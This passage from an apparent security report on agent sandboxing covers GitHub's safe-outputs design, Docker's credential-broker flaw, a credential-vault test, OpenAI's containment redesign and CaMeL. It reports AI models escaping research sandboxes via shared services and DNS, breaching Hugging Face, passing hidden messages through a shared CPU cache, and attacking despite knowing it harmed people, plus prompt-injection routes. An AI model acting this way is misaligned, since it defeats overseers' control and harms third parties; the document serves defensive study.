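This resembles the shared sandbox that Ubl and Arora considered insufficient, except that GitHub keeps the keys outside it and uses the proxy and the gateway as credential brokers.

According to the March account, GitHub wanted agents to have "zero access to secrets". GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft whose current version dates from 1 October, is slightly looser and lets the agent hold a read-only token. An attacker who stole this token would gain little from a public repository but could read the source code of a private one.

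Like other brokers, the API proxy prevents credential theft but not misuse. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns that the proxy doesn't check which program in the agent container is calling it, so a hostile script could run up a bill.

### What still holds when a layer fails

GitHub groups its protections into three layers. The substrate layer consists of the virtual machine, the container software and the trusted containers. The configuration layer determines how the containers connect, and the planning layer divides the work into stages.

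| Layer | How it can fail | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate | A flaw in the kernel, container software, firewall or gateway lets the agent out | Possibly nothing on that machine |
| Configuration | The author allows too many domains or puts a powerful token in the wrong container | The agent still can't read other containers' memory, but it can use whatever the mistake gave it |
| Planning | A limit is too generous, or a filter misses something | The containers stay separate, and the agent still has no write token |

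Each layer limits the damage from failures in the layers above it but depends on the layers below. An agent that escaped its container could take the model key and the MCP credentials from the runner. It probably couldn't take the write token, which belongs to a later job, because each job on GitHub's hosted runners normally gets a new machine. A company that reuses its own machines between jobs loses this protection, since the agent could leave behind a program that steals the token when the later job runs.

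### Sharing the runner's files

Coding agents need a project's compilers, interpreters and scripts. Installing them inside the container would repeat setup that Actions already does and require the firewall to allow more download sites. GitHub's solution in March was to make the runner's whole disk visible in the container as read-only and cover selected folders with empty ones. It then started the agent in a chroot, an operating-system feature that makes one folder look like the whole disk. Build tools stayed in their usual locations, but the agent couldn't change them or see the files in the covered folders.

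This works only if every folder that needs covering is covered. A credential saved anywhere else stays readable, a problem similar to the incomplete denylists in OpenClaw's security advisories. *Security Architecture* instead describes a container that receives only some system folders, as read-only, plus the runner's home and temporary folders with write access. Listing what to share is safer than listing what to hide, but sharing the home folder is risky because a login before the agent starts could leave a token there, as with Codex's setup phase.

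### From an issue to a pull request

Suppose a contributor to a public project reports that the program crashes when a file name contains an accent. A workflow that fixes bugs may open one pull request per run.

*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes a filter that rates content by who wrote it and whether a maintainer has endorsed it. The MCP gateway removes anything rated below the workflow's threshold before it reaches the model.

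| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Code and pull requests that are already part of the main branch |
| Approved | Content from the project's owners, members and collaborators |
| Unapproved | Content from contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Content from everyone else, except users the project has blocked |

According to GitHub, private repositories have no filter unless the workflow's author sets one, but public repositories have a default threshold of "approved". The contributor's report therefore falls below the threshold. A maintainer can read it and add a label that raises this one issue to "approved". The author can also lower the threshold for the whole workflow, as in the maintenance workflow in GitHub's *Example*, which has to read contributors' issues.

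When a maintainer adds the label, ordinary software first cleans the issue's text by disabling HTML tags and removing links to untrusted sites, although an instruction in plain English would survive. The agent then finds the faulty function, edits its own copy of the code and runs the tests. It has no permission to push the change to GitHub, so it calls a tool that requests a pull request with a title and description. The safe-outputs server behind this tool checks the form of the request, adds it to a file and reports success, though nothing on GitHub has changed.

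When the agent exits, a script searches its output files for the exact values of known secrets and masks them. Actions then stores the request and the code changes for the later jobs. In one of those jobs, a second agent without write permission looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds nothing, the write job starts and runs six checks in a fixed order.

| Check | What it does | Result in the example |
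|---|---|---|
| Structure | Rejects missing or unexpected fields | The title and description are there |
| Number | Rejects every request of a type if there are more than the limit | One request, with a limit of one |
| Text | Removes hidden characters and disables unauthorised mentions of users | The description stays readable, but notifies no strangers |
| Links | Removes links to unlisted sites, if the author has set a list | There are no outside links |
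| Repository | Rejects targets that the author hasn't allowed | The request concerns the workflow's own repository |
| References | Replaces temporary labels with real issue numbers | There are none to replace |

The job then creates a branch and opens a draft pull request, with a footer linking to the run that produced it. The maintainer can read the changes, ask for more work or merge them.

The number limit applies to each run separately, so an attacker who can start fifty runs by opening fifty issues could get fifty pull requests, even with a limit of one.

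The write job could easily become a confused deputy, so GitHub lets the agent decide as little as possible. When the agent asks to comment on an issue, for example, the job normally takes the issue number from the event that started the workflow and ignores any number the agent supplies. An injected instruction can still change the comment's text, but not which issue it appears on.

### What has changed since March

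The specification's history shows that GitHub has both tightened and loosened the design since its March account.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March | Separates notes saved between runs by trust level | Tighter: less trusted runs can't plant notes for more trusted ones |
| 19 April | Adds an experimental way to merge pull requests | Looser, though not for the main branch |
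| 15 May | Defines what happens when the threat scan only warns | Looser than stopping the whole workflow |
| 15 August | Lets workflows approve test runs that are waiting for permission | Looser, with limits on which runs qualify |
| 12 September | Extends the rule on targets to issue updates and labels | Tighter: the agent can't redirect them |
| 23 September | Restricts how trusted software identifies repositories in the workspace | Tighter: planted settings are less likely to mislead it |
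| 29 September | Restricts the flow of private data to public places | Tighter, unless the author opts out |

The change of 23 September concerns a weakness like the one in Codex's workspace. Trusted software had to work out which repository each folder belonged to, but it could not safely rely on settings in a folder the agent can edit. GitHub now requires the software to consult a list made before the agent started, and to check the author's allowlist before it pushes anything.

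This addition also makes it unclear whether the safe-outputs server has access to GitHub. In the specification's main diagram it has none, but in the text on this threat it holds the GitHub token and later pushes code. If the text is right, a container that handles the agent's requests while the agent is running has a credential worth stealing. A team relying on the separation should check its compiled workflow to see where the token goes.

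### Private data in public places

A read-only token may still cause a leak if the agent can get text published. In July 2026, Levi reported in *GitLost* that an issue posted in an organisation's public repository could get an agent to reveal data from the organisation's private repositories. Levi works for Noma Security, which sells protection for agents. The failed assumption was that reading is harmless as long as something checks what the agent writes. The checks cover a comment's form and destination, but they can't detect that a paragraph in it came from a private file.

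According to GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a workflow can't read other repositories unless its author supplies a token that allows it. Keeping such a token out of any workflow that writes in public would remove this risk more reliably than adding another output filter.

GitHub Next had described a way to close the gap. Every source and destination has a set of secrecy tags, and an agent allowed to read a private repository carries that repository's tag. The agent may write only to destinations that have all of its tags. A public issue doesn't have the private repository's tag, so this rule would block the comment whatever its contents. At the time, GitHub tracked the tags without enforcing the rule. The September specification requires a simpler restriction on public destinations. Workflow authors can turn this restriction off unless they compile the workflow in strict mode.

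The restriction also covers logs, because anyone who can read a public repository can read its Actions logs, including any private data in them. The firewall records network destinations, the API proxy records details of model requests, and the MCP gateway records tool calls and the items its filter removed. GitHub also records sensitive actions inside the agent container, such as reading environment variables. An investigator can combine these records to reconstruct a run and help explain a leak. The records made outside the agent container are harder for a hijacked agent to alter.

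### What reviewers still have to catch

A harmful change can pass every check. In the accent example, an injected instruction might lead the agent to fix the crash but also remove the test that keeps file names inside the program's own folder. The request would still have the right fields, stay within the limit and concern the right repository. Text cleaning wouldn't help, because it applies to titles and descriptions, not to the code. GitHub acknowledges that an agent may produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits.

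The threat scan might detect the missing test, but it uses the same AI engine as the first agent, with different instructions, and GitHub's architecture documents give no error rate for it. It also reads the first agent's output, which could contain planted instructions. Anthropic kept that kind of text away from the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. Teams can add conventional code scanners, which are not affected by injected instructions but mostly find known kinds of flaws.

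If the scan finds a problem in warn mode, the pull request still appears, with a prominent caution and a label. The same happens, with a different label, if the scan crashes. More drastic actions, such as merging or closing a pull request, don't go ahead. This is sensible if someone reads the warning, but it leaves the decision to the reviewer.

When the product launched in February, agents' pull requests always needed human approval, according to Itdaily's *GitHub launches Agentic Workflows for automated repository management*. The experimental merge operation still cannot merge into the main branch or any protected branch. It can merge only into a branch that has its own open pull request, so the code has to pass another review before it reaches the main branch. However, that reviewer may not be a person, because GitHub's *Copilot code review* announced this autumn that the company's AI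 reviewer can now approve pull requests. A team that accepted its approval instead of a person's would be relying on models to write, scan and approve the same change.

In GitHub's June announcement, May Walter, chief technology officer of Hud.io, says the hard part is trusting an agent's pull request enough to merge it, not getting the agent to open one. A pull request gives a reviewer more information than a permission prompt does, but reviewers can still develop approval fatigue if agents send dozens of routine changes a week. Keeping limits low and changes small probably helps more than adding another automatic check, because it leaves people time to read the code.

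Reviewers also need to read the pull request early enough, because its tests may run before anyone has looked at it, and they execute whatever the agent wrote. Before a workflow approves a waiting test run, GitHub requires it to check that the pull request hasn't changed any protected files, but an ordinary test file can also do harm. If the test job has valuable credentials, a person should approve the run after reading the changes.

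## Docker Sandboxes and credentials that stay outside the sandbox

GitHub's API proxy lets an agent use a model key without holding it. Docker Sandboxes does the same for many more services, on a developer's computer. It runs coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex in virtual machines and keeps the developer's keys on the host, where a credential broker adds them to approved requests. In November 2026, a researcher showed that the broker could send those keys to an attacker.

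### From a placeholder to a real key

Suppose a developer wants an agent to fix a bug and open a pull request. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the developer first stores a GitHub token in the host's keychain. On a Linux machine without a keychain, the token goes into an ordinary file, which any program running as the developer can read.

The agent comes in a kit, a package that holds its configuration. The kit lists the services the agent needs, the domains that should receive each credential, and the header (a labelled field in a web request) that carries the credential. Unless the kit is Docker's own, the developer must approve each credential and its domains, and Docker records the approval in a file on the host.

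Programs inside the sandbox see only a placeholder, such as "proxy-managed", in place of the token. When a program sends a request to GitHub, a proxy on the host intercepts it and checks whether the destination matches a service that the kit declared. If it does, the proxy fetches the real token, writes it into the header and forwards the request. The program gets the reply without holding the token.

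The proxy does this only for encrypted web requests. For SSH, Docker connects the sandbox to the host's SSH agent, a program that signs data with the developer's private key on request, so the key stays on the host.

Kits can also request a credential for installation only. The proxy then stops adding that credential before the agent starts, unless the agent needs a credential for the same domain. This option would have suited the download token in the Codex example.

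### Copying a key and misusing it

Like Vercel's proxy, Docker's broker is meant to stop code in the sandbox from copying a credential, but it does much less to stop the code from misusing one. It adds the GitHub token to the request that opens the pull request, but also to a request that deletes a branch, as long as the token allows it. Similarly, a hijacked program can't copy the SSH private key, but it can request a signature and create a commit that appears to come from the developer. According to Docker's *Codex*, Codex runs in these sandboxes without approval prompts by default, so nobody has to confirm such an action.

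Preventing programs from copying a key still improves security considerably. Tuttle points out that any program in a sandbox can read a key stored there and send it elsewhere, and that a thief can keep using the key long after the sandbox stops. With a broker, the key can be misused only from inside the sandbox, and only while the sandbox is running.

Even the protection against copying has weak points. A service may repeat a request's headers in an error message, which would bring the real key back into the sandbox. For custom secrets, which developers link to a domain by hand, Docker's proxy searches the replies and masks the key. Docker warns that the search can't recognise every form in which a service might return the key. A kit's settings can also let the tokens from an OAuth sign-in reach the sandbox unmasked.

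According to an earlier version of Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy replaced a custom secret's placeholder anywhere in a request, including the body. It now does so only in chosen headers. This is safer because a key inserted into the body could become part of a comment or document that the service stores and later displays.

More detailed rules can reduce misuse. Vercel lets developers add a credential only to requests with a certain method and path, such as those that submit a result. Requests that don't match still reach the service without the credential, so blocking them requires a final rule that rejects everything else. Even then, code allowed to submit results can submit false ones.

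### An approval that the proxy never checked

CVE-2026-136998, a flaw in Docker, broke the protection against copying credentials. Peyton Kennedy, who found it, explains in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* that once a developer had approved a third-party kit, a later update to the kit could send the real key to an attacker.

According to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026), the flaw arose because the proxy never read Docker's record of the domains that the developer had approved. It checked only whether some approval existed for the service, then let the kit's latest version determine where the key went. Kennedy wrote that the approved domains "play no part in that decision".

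The design depended on a kit not changing after the developer approved it. But sandboxes load kits from a registry, a Git reference or a local folder, and the contents can change while the address stays the same. In Kennedy's test, the changed kit triggered no new prompt, and the approval remained valid after the original sandbox was gone.

A network allowlist would not have helped, because the updated kit could also add its own server to the list without approval. E2B's *internet access* describes a broker in which a rule that adds a credential for a host doesn't by itself allow connections to that host. Keeping credential and connection rules separate is a safeguard only if the same untrusted package can't change both.

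| Aspect | Details |
|---|---|
| Affected versions | From 0.43.0, released on 15 September 2026, up to but not including 0.55.0 |
| Operating systems | macOS, Windows and Linux |
| Services | 13 built-in integrations share the faulty code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and Google; Kennedy tested Anthropic's with a dummy key |
| Severity out of 10 | Under CVSS 3.1, Kennedy's score is 8.2; under CVSS 4.0, Kennedy's is 6.9 and Docker's is 5.6 |
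| Known attacks | None as of 1 December 2026 |
| Cloud sandboxes | Unclear whether they ever shared the faulty check |

The two CVSS 4.0 scores differ because only Kennedy's, the higher one, counts harm to the account behind a stolen key. A credential broker exists mainly to prevent that harm, so Kennedy's score seems the better guide. Stored keys are also available to every sandbox on the machine unless the developer restricts them, so one bad kit could expose a key that many projects use.

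Docker released the fix in version 0.55.0 on 30 November. According to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026), the proxy now adds credentials only for approved destinations. SC Media advises users to upgrade, review their approvals and replace their keys if they notice suspicious activity. Docker's log is a poor place to look for such activity because it recorded the connection as allowed without showing that the proxy had added a key. Developers who used a third-party kit with an affected version are better off checking the service's usage records or just replacing the key.

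An earlier Docker flaw also came from a check that the software made only once. OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) reports that Docker Sandboxes blocked ICMP, a protocol mostly used for network diagnostics, when it created a network, but not when Docker's background service restarted and rebuilt the network. Complete mediation, which requires a check on every access, rules out both mistakes.

### What an approval has to cover

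An approval should tie a credential to a specific destination and to the code requesting it, and the broker should check all three each time it uses the credential.

| What the approval leaves out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Credential | Approval to use a limited test key also covers the developer's main key |
| Destination | The broker sends the key to a server that the developer never approved |
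| Requesting code | A different program, or a changed one, uses the key at the approved destination |

Docker's fix checks where a key is sent but apparently not which code requests it. In the current documentation, the approvals file lists domains under each service and has no entry for a kit or its version. A second kit that requests the same service and domains would therefore seem to need no new approval, and neither would an update that kept the same domains but changed everything else. Either could misuse the key, though neither could send it to other domains.

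A stricter broker could store a fingerprint of the kit with each approval and ask again whenever the kit changes. But if kits change every week, developers will probably start accepting the prompts without reading them, as many Claude Code users did. A company can avoid this by reviewing one version and giving that exact version to everyone.

Fingerprints can't identify the code that an agent writes as it works. That code runs in the same virtual machine as the kit, and a proxy outside it may be unable to determine which program sent a request, so the broker can often identify only the sandbox. This is a good reason to give each sandbox one job and only the credentials for that job. Docker lets developers restrict a stored key to one sandbox, which is safer than the default.

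### When an approved server passes data on

Checking where data is sent doesn't control what the destination does with it. In October 2026, the security company AIR reported a flaw of this kind in Vercel Sandbox's network filter. Smalley explains that an approved server may contact a second server while validating a digital certificate, and that request can carry data from the sandbox. The filter can't block the request because the sandbox itself never connects to the second server.

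AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel had asked for time to find a patch because it was not yet clear how to fix the problem. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw, but could not rule out that someone had.

The filter relied on data sent to an approved server staying there, much as Cowork's filter relied on data sent to Anthropic reaching the user's own account. A working broker limits the damage, since a key that never enters the sandbox can't leak this way, but the broker doesn't protect source code or customer records in the workspace.

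Vercel's documentation describes a related limit. When a rule only allows a domain, the firewall reads just the host name at the start of an encrypted connection, so it can't determine which of several websites on a shared server receives the request. When a rule also adds a credential, the firewall decrypts the request and can also set the host name inside it. Otherwise, Vercel recommends allowing specific host names on servers that serve nothing else.

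### A key that generated code can read

Some credentials have to be inside the sandbox. OpenAI's Agents API lets developers run an agent's tools on machines they provide. The executor, the program that connects such a machine to OpenAI's service, must hold an environment key to authenticate. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that generated code can read this key.

OpenAI limits the harm by allowing this environment key only to connect environments. A separate application key, which OpenAI tells developers to keep outside the environment, can manage sessions, run the model and, if the developer allows it, manage stored secrets. If a single key did both jobs, a script that read it could run up the developer's bill or reach the stored secrets. A stolen environment key could still connect an unintended machine, so developers should revoke it if they suspect a leak.

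For other companies' services, OpenAI recommends a credential broker where possible. It also warns about the common practice of keeping passwords in a secrets manager but copying them into the environment when the agent starts. Generated code can then read the copies.

21st.dev's *Security & limits* describes a similar arrangement, in which the sandbox receives a short-lived signed token that identifies the user, the team and the credentials available for that run. A broker keeps the real credentials, and someone who stole the token could use it only to reach the broker.

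### Testing a vault from inside

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* describes one of the few published tests of a working broker. Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments on Corvic Security Vault on 27 September 2026. According to the paper, code in this system receives only the name of a connector, a record that links a stored credential to one service. The vault adds the credential outside the sandbox.

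One experiment used a connector for FRED, an economic data service, and the other used one for GitHub. The team wrote down the expected result of each probe in advance. Code in the sandbox then searched its environment variables and 12 common credential locations, contacted two unrelated services, and called three "echo" services that send back whatever they receive. If the vault had wrongly attached a key to one of these calls, the echo service would have sent it back.

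| What the team tested | Probes |
|---|---|
| The vault adds a credential only for the connector's own service | 5 |
| Environment variables contain no credential | 2 |
| The tested file locations contain no credential | 2 |
| Unrelated services receive no credential | 2 |
| Running code can't see the credential | 2 |
| The sandbox can't obtain a cloud identity | 2 |
| An authorised request works | 1 |

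All 16 probes gave the expected result. The authorised request to GitHub was an important check because a sandbox with no network connection could have passed the other probes. The FRED connector failed to log in because the vault was set to put the key in a header, but FRED expects it in the web address. The failure exposed nothing, and the team counted it as a configuration fault, not a security one. The only evidence of a successful login therefore comes from GitHub.

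The researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault, and they tested it in the company's own tenant, its separate account on the platform. They call the study small and purposive. They did not test redirects, login token renewal, browser tools or an approved service that had become malicious, and they did not verify how the vault encrypts secrets or separates customers from each other. None of the probes changed a connector after approval, so they could have missed a flaw like Docker's.

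The paper also scores eight threats before and after adding a vault, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum of 25. The scores are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, but they reflect the difference between copying a credential and misusing it. The score for finding a credential in the sandbox falls from 20 to 4, while the score for a connector with too many permissions falls only from 20 to 15, because a vault doesn't reduce what a valid token can do.

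Brokers also gather many credentials in one place. According to the paper, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed in June 2024 unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for their applications. It told the affected users to replace those secrets. A team that adopts a broker still needs a quick way to revoke all the credentials in it.

### Brokers compared with short-lived tokens

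Another way to limit the damage is to give the sandbox a short-lived token with few permissions. Generated code can copy the token, but the copy soon stops working. The service that issued the token enforces its limits, so this protection doesn't depend on a proxy and can extend to databases and other systems that a web proxy can't handle.

| Method | Can code copy the credential? | What is a copy worth? | What can hijacked code do during the run? |
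|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key in the sandbox | Yes | Everything the key allows, until someone revokes it | Everything the key allows |
| Long-lived key behind a broker | No, if the broker works | Nothing, since there is no copy | Everything that the key and the broker's rules allow |
| Short-lived, narrow token in the sandbox | Yes | A few permissions, until it expires | Those few permissions |
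| Short-lived, narrow token behind a broker | No, if the broker works | Nothing, since there is no copy | Those few permissions, within the broker's rules |

A short token lifetime mainly limits misuse after a job ends. Suppose a job takes two hours, an injected instruction takes over after 30 minutes, and the harness renews a 15-minute token whenever it expires. The hijacked code can misuse the service for the remaining 90 minutes, just as it could with a broker. A stolen token may still work for up to 15 minutes after the job ends, and a script can delete a repository in seconds. Narrow permissions do more to reduce the damage during the run.

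Some systems combine the two methods. Vercel can forward selected requests to a proxy that the developer controls, along with a signed token that names the team, the project and the sandbox. The token is valid for only one proxy address, so a thief can't use it with another proxy that checks the address. Tuttle suggests that the developer's proxy could exchange the token for a credential with narrow permissions, which would never enter the sandbox.

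Lens' *Credential Bindings* describes a proxy for Kubernetes, software that manages groups of servers. The proxy forwards requests under the agent's own identity, so administrators can give the agent fewer permissions than its owner has. For Amazon's cloud, Lens uses temporary credentials labelled with the agent's identity and project. These labels can help an investigator tell the agent's actions from those of the person who started it.

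Some services don't offer narrow tokens, only keys with full access to the account. For these, a broker that restricts methods and paths is probably the best protection available. If the service's interface is too varied for those restrictions, a separate account with little in it is safer than the developer's own.

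## OpenAI's research environment and the services that sandboxes share

A company that runs thousands of sandboxes rarely gives each one its own supporting services. The sandboxes may share a credential broker, a package server, a web cache and a log collector. In OpenAI's research environment, separate containers relied on a shared package server. In July 2026, agents under evaluation passed through that server and reached Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model caused the breach.

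### The design before July 2026

OpenAI's researchers wanted each agent to have a usable computer. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, every run had its own container. Depending on the task, the agent could use a shell, Python, a browser or a package installer. OpenAI controlled network access separately from the container, so an agent could have a shell without internet access. Some runs had no internet access or tools, while others had limited browsing.

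Agents often need a software library partway through a task. OpenAI did not want containers to contact public package registries directly, so it ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package server. Containers requested packages from Artifactory, which could download them from the internet. This also made installation more reliable. Some runs could read web pages through a centrally controlled cache.

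Many runs logged in to Artifactory with the same credential. However, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company intended most agents to work in isolation from one another.

Agents in the research environment could install packages as they worked, so Artifactory had to stay reachable throughout the run. The original Codex cloud service, in contrast, installed packages before the agent started.

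### Why a shared service is part of the boundary

A container with no internet connection could still reach Artifactory, which could reach public registries. The network limits held only if Artifactory refused every request except genuine package downloads. Artifactory was therefore part of the security boundary, although its main purpose was to distribute software.

A package server is poorly suited to that role because it also handles uploads, accounts, plugins and many file formats, and a flaw in any of these could let a request through. A simple firewall that compares addresses with a list, by contrast, is small enough to review closely. A stronger sandbox around each agent wouldn't stop the agent from calling a permitted service.

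The server also connected the containers to one another. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, points out that every agent could write to Artifactory and read what other agents had written. They could therefore exchange messages without exploiting any flaw. Read-only access or separate storage for each run would have closed the most direct channel.

Many runs logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, so it couldn't use the login to give one run fewer permissions, trace a request to a particular run, or cut off a single run. If one agent gained extra permissions for the account, every other agent using the account could use them too. OpenAI had wanted its controls to make each model's network actions visible and attributable, which the shared login made harder.

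Each run needs its own identity, with permissions that expire when the run ends. A credential broker alone would not be enough, because Artifactory would still treat all runs as a single user.

### What OpenAI changed

After the incident, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters if their runs could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed each type of work before allowing that work to resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The new design accounts for the possibility that an attacker will take over a run, a supporting service or a whole machine, perhaps through a previously unknown flaw.

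| Part of the design | Before July 2026 | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Risky code | A container for each run | A virtual machine for high-risk or untrusted code |
| Network isolation | Limits outside the container, which varied by task | Separate limits at the sandbox and across the cluster |
| Internet access for high-risk work | Some runs had no direct access, but could reach services that did | No direct or indirect access, apart from a cached service for specific tasks |
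| Supporting services | A shared package server, with one credential for many runs | Services that OpenAI isolates, restricts, replaces or removes |
| Control of the limits | Too little protection against changes from inside | Technical controls that stop runs and compromised services from changing their own limits or opening new routes |

The virtual machines give risky code its own kernel, but the rule on indirect access addresses the package server more directly. A team applying this rule has to trace every service a sandbox can reach, then every service those services can reach. They should also trace cloud accounts and private network links, which OpenAI's report lists as possible routes out.

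The cached service needs the same scrutiny. If it only holds saved pages, an agent that takes it over gets those pages. If it fetches live pages on request, then like Artifactory it has an internet connection that an agent might misuse. OpenAI's August plan allowed live fetching for other research work, but only case by case and under the same security controls.

OpenAI also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that an account keeps even when it doesn't need them. It says the work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August, many runs involving Astra, its next model, were still waiting to move to the new environment. Monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their output.

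### Two controls that fail together

OpenAI's report calls for several independent controls for each security objective, but controls can look independent when they aren't. Suppose a team protects an agent with two firewalls, made by different companies and managed by different people. The first lets the sandbox connect only to the package server. The second blocks all traffic leaving the cluster, except traffic from the package server, which has to download packages. An attacker who takes over the package server gets past both firewalls because each makes an exception for it.

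Suppose also that the attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of defeating each firewall and a 1 in 100 chance of taking over the package server. If the firewalls were independent and had no exceptions, the attacker would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past both. With the exceptions, the chance is about 1 in 100, so the second firewall adds almost no protection.

The team can make the second firewall useful by removing its exception. A separate job outside the cluster could download approved packages and copy them to the package server, which would have no outside connection. The job must not accept requests or files from the server, or it would become another route out. An attacker who took over the package server would then control the packages but would still have to defeat the second firewall.

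Other dependencies are easier to miss. If both firewalls load their rules from one configuration service, an attacker who controls that service can open both. A monitor that reads only the package server's logs is unreliable once the server is compromised. A team can look for such dependencies by imagining that an attacker controls each component in turn and listing every control that would stop working. OpenAI's plan describes the sandbox and cluster limits as independent, but it doesn't specify where each gets its rules, so an outsider can't apply this test to them.

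Controls can also lose their independence over time. According to OpenAI's report, several seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to create a gap. OpenAI therefore plans to have its own models test the boundaries regularly. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should not continue this kind of training without structured safety documentation. It would be useful for that documentation to list what each control depends on.

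### Later failures and the November account

According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a research model gained limited internet access in September through another supporting service, a misconfigured DNS service, which translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the run took about two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

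Later that month, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described an offline environment that the company uses its strongest models to attack. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that frontier models now train on a stored copy of the web, which removes the need to fetch live pages.

The environment still needed connections for metrics, logs and authentication. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) reports that the attacking agents reached outside addresses through the metrics service. Agents in separate virtual machines also exchanged messages through a shared processor, although they received hints in most of those tests. OpenAI says it fixed the problems and added monitoring. Running the riskiest work on separate physical computers would remove the shared processor, but at considerable cost.

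OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes three nested barriers for research: a sandbox that restricts permissions, a virtual machine, and a network and cloud boundary around the whole cluster. OpenAI's models keep testing these barriers, and the company monitors all output from its frontier models. Monitoring automatically alerts the security team and stops the run if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

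A central system called Control Room can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the systems that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. The delay occurs because those systems briefly reuse an earlier permission check, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the models stop too. Stopping them is sensible when Control Room crashes, but an attacker who took it over might be able to keep a model running, so Control Room shouldn't be the only way to stop one.

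OpenAI relies on containment during research because it doesn't yet consider alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) enough to prevent harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) likewise says that test environments must prevent harm no matter how models behave. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to replay an incident from the institute's cybersecurity tests. They found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

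OpenAI tests a model before its staff start using it in their daily work. After that, the model can reach the internet, Slack, OpenAI's source code and internal infrastructure, and OpenAI relies more on alignment, automatic checks and monitoring than on isolation. Slack and code repositories are also shared storage, where one agent can leave text for another to read. Running agents in separate containers therefore does little to isolate them from each other if they can all use the same channels.

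### A new kind of attacker or an old design fault

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and argues in its report that security teams should no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction. Agents can continue across tasks, share discoveries and combine weaknesses that look minor on their own. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes that the company underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities.

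Horatau, a security engineer, instead sees "a classic security isolation/segregation failure". Designers of browser sandboxes have long assumed that hostile code will eventually escape, so they also limit the damage it can do afterwards. OpenAI put models with strong hacking skills in an environment where every agent could reach a service connected to the internet. In Horatau's view, almost everything OpenAI's report attributes to the models' capabilities also depended on the environment.

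Horatau has the stronger case on the cause. Isolation and least privilege are old principles, and OpenAI agrees in its report that they remain vital. A sandbox for hostile code also has to allow for previously unknown flaws, like those OpenAI reports the agents exploited. OpenAI makes a better case that such mistakes have become more dangerous. An ordinary build job installs packages from a server and then stops, so a weakness in the server might go unnoticed for years. An agent that can't finish its task may look for another way, and it can try many approaches quickly.

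The October tests partly support both readings. OpenAI's models found routes out of a much stronger environment, which suggests that conventional separation may not be enough for the most capable models. But one route again ran through a supporting service, the kind of weakness that Horatau describes. Security experts cited in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) said that models with the strongest hacking skills may need completely isolated test environments. Most companies running ordinary coding agents can't isolate them completely, because the agents need packages, repositories and a model service. These companies can still give each run its own credential and block outside connections from any shared service that doesn't need them.

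## CaMeL and programs written before untrusted data is read

Sandboxes, credential brokers and network limits restrict generated code as if it were hostile, because the agent that wrote it may have read hostile text. If the model writes the whole program before reading anything except the user's request, no third party can have influenced the program. The program then deserves about as much trust as the request, though the data it later handles deserves less.

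CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is a research system that applies this idea. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL bases trust on influence, both for the program and for every value the program handles.

### From two models to a program

The design grew out of Willison's blog post *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which proposed dividing an assistant into two models and a controller. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, and has no tools. The controller is ordinary software that carries out actions and stores the results under names such as $VAR1.

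If the user wants a summary of the latest email, the privileged model directs the controller to fetch the email, have the quarantined model summarise it, and display the summary. The privileged model receives only the names of the stored results, so instructions hidden in the email can't reach it. Willison made one exception for answers from a fixed list of categories, which the privileged model can receive directly because the controller can check that they are on the list.

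Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. Debenedetti and colleagues later also pointed out a security flaw. The quarantined model can't start an action, but it supplies values that actions use. If the plan is to send a document to Bob's address, an attacker can steal the document with text that changes the address, without changing the plan.

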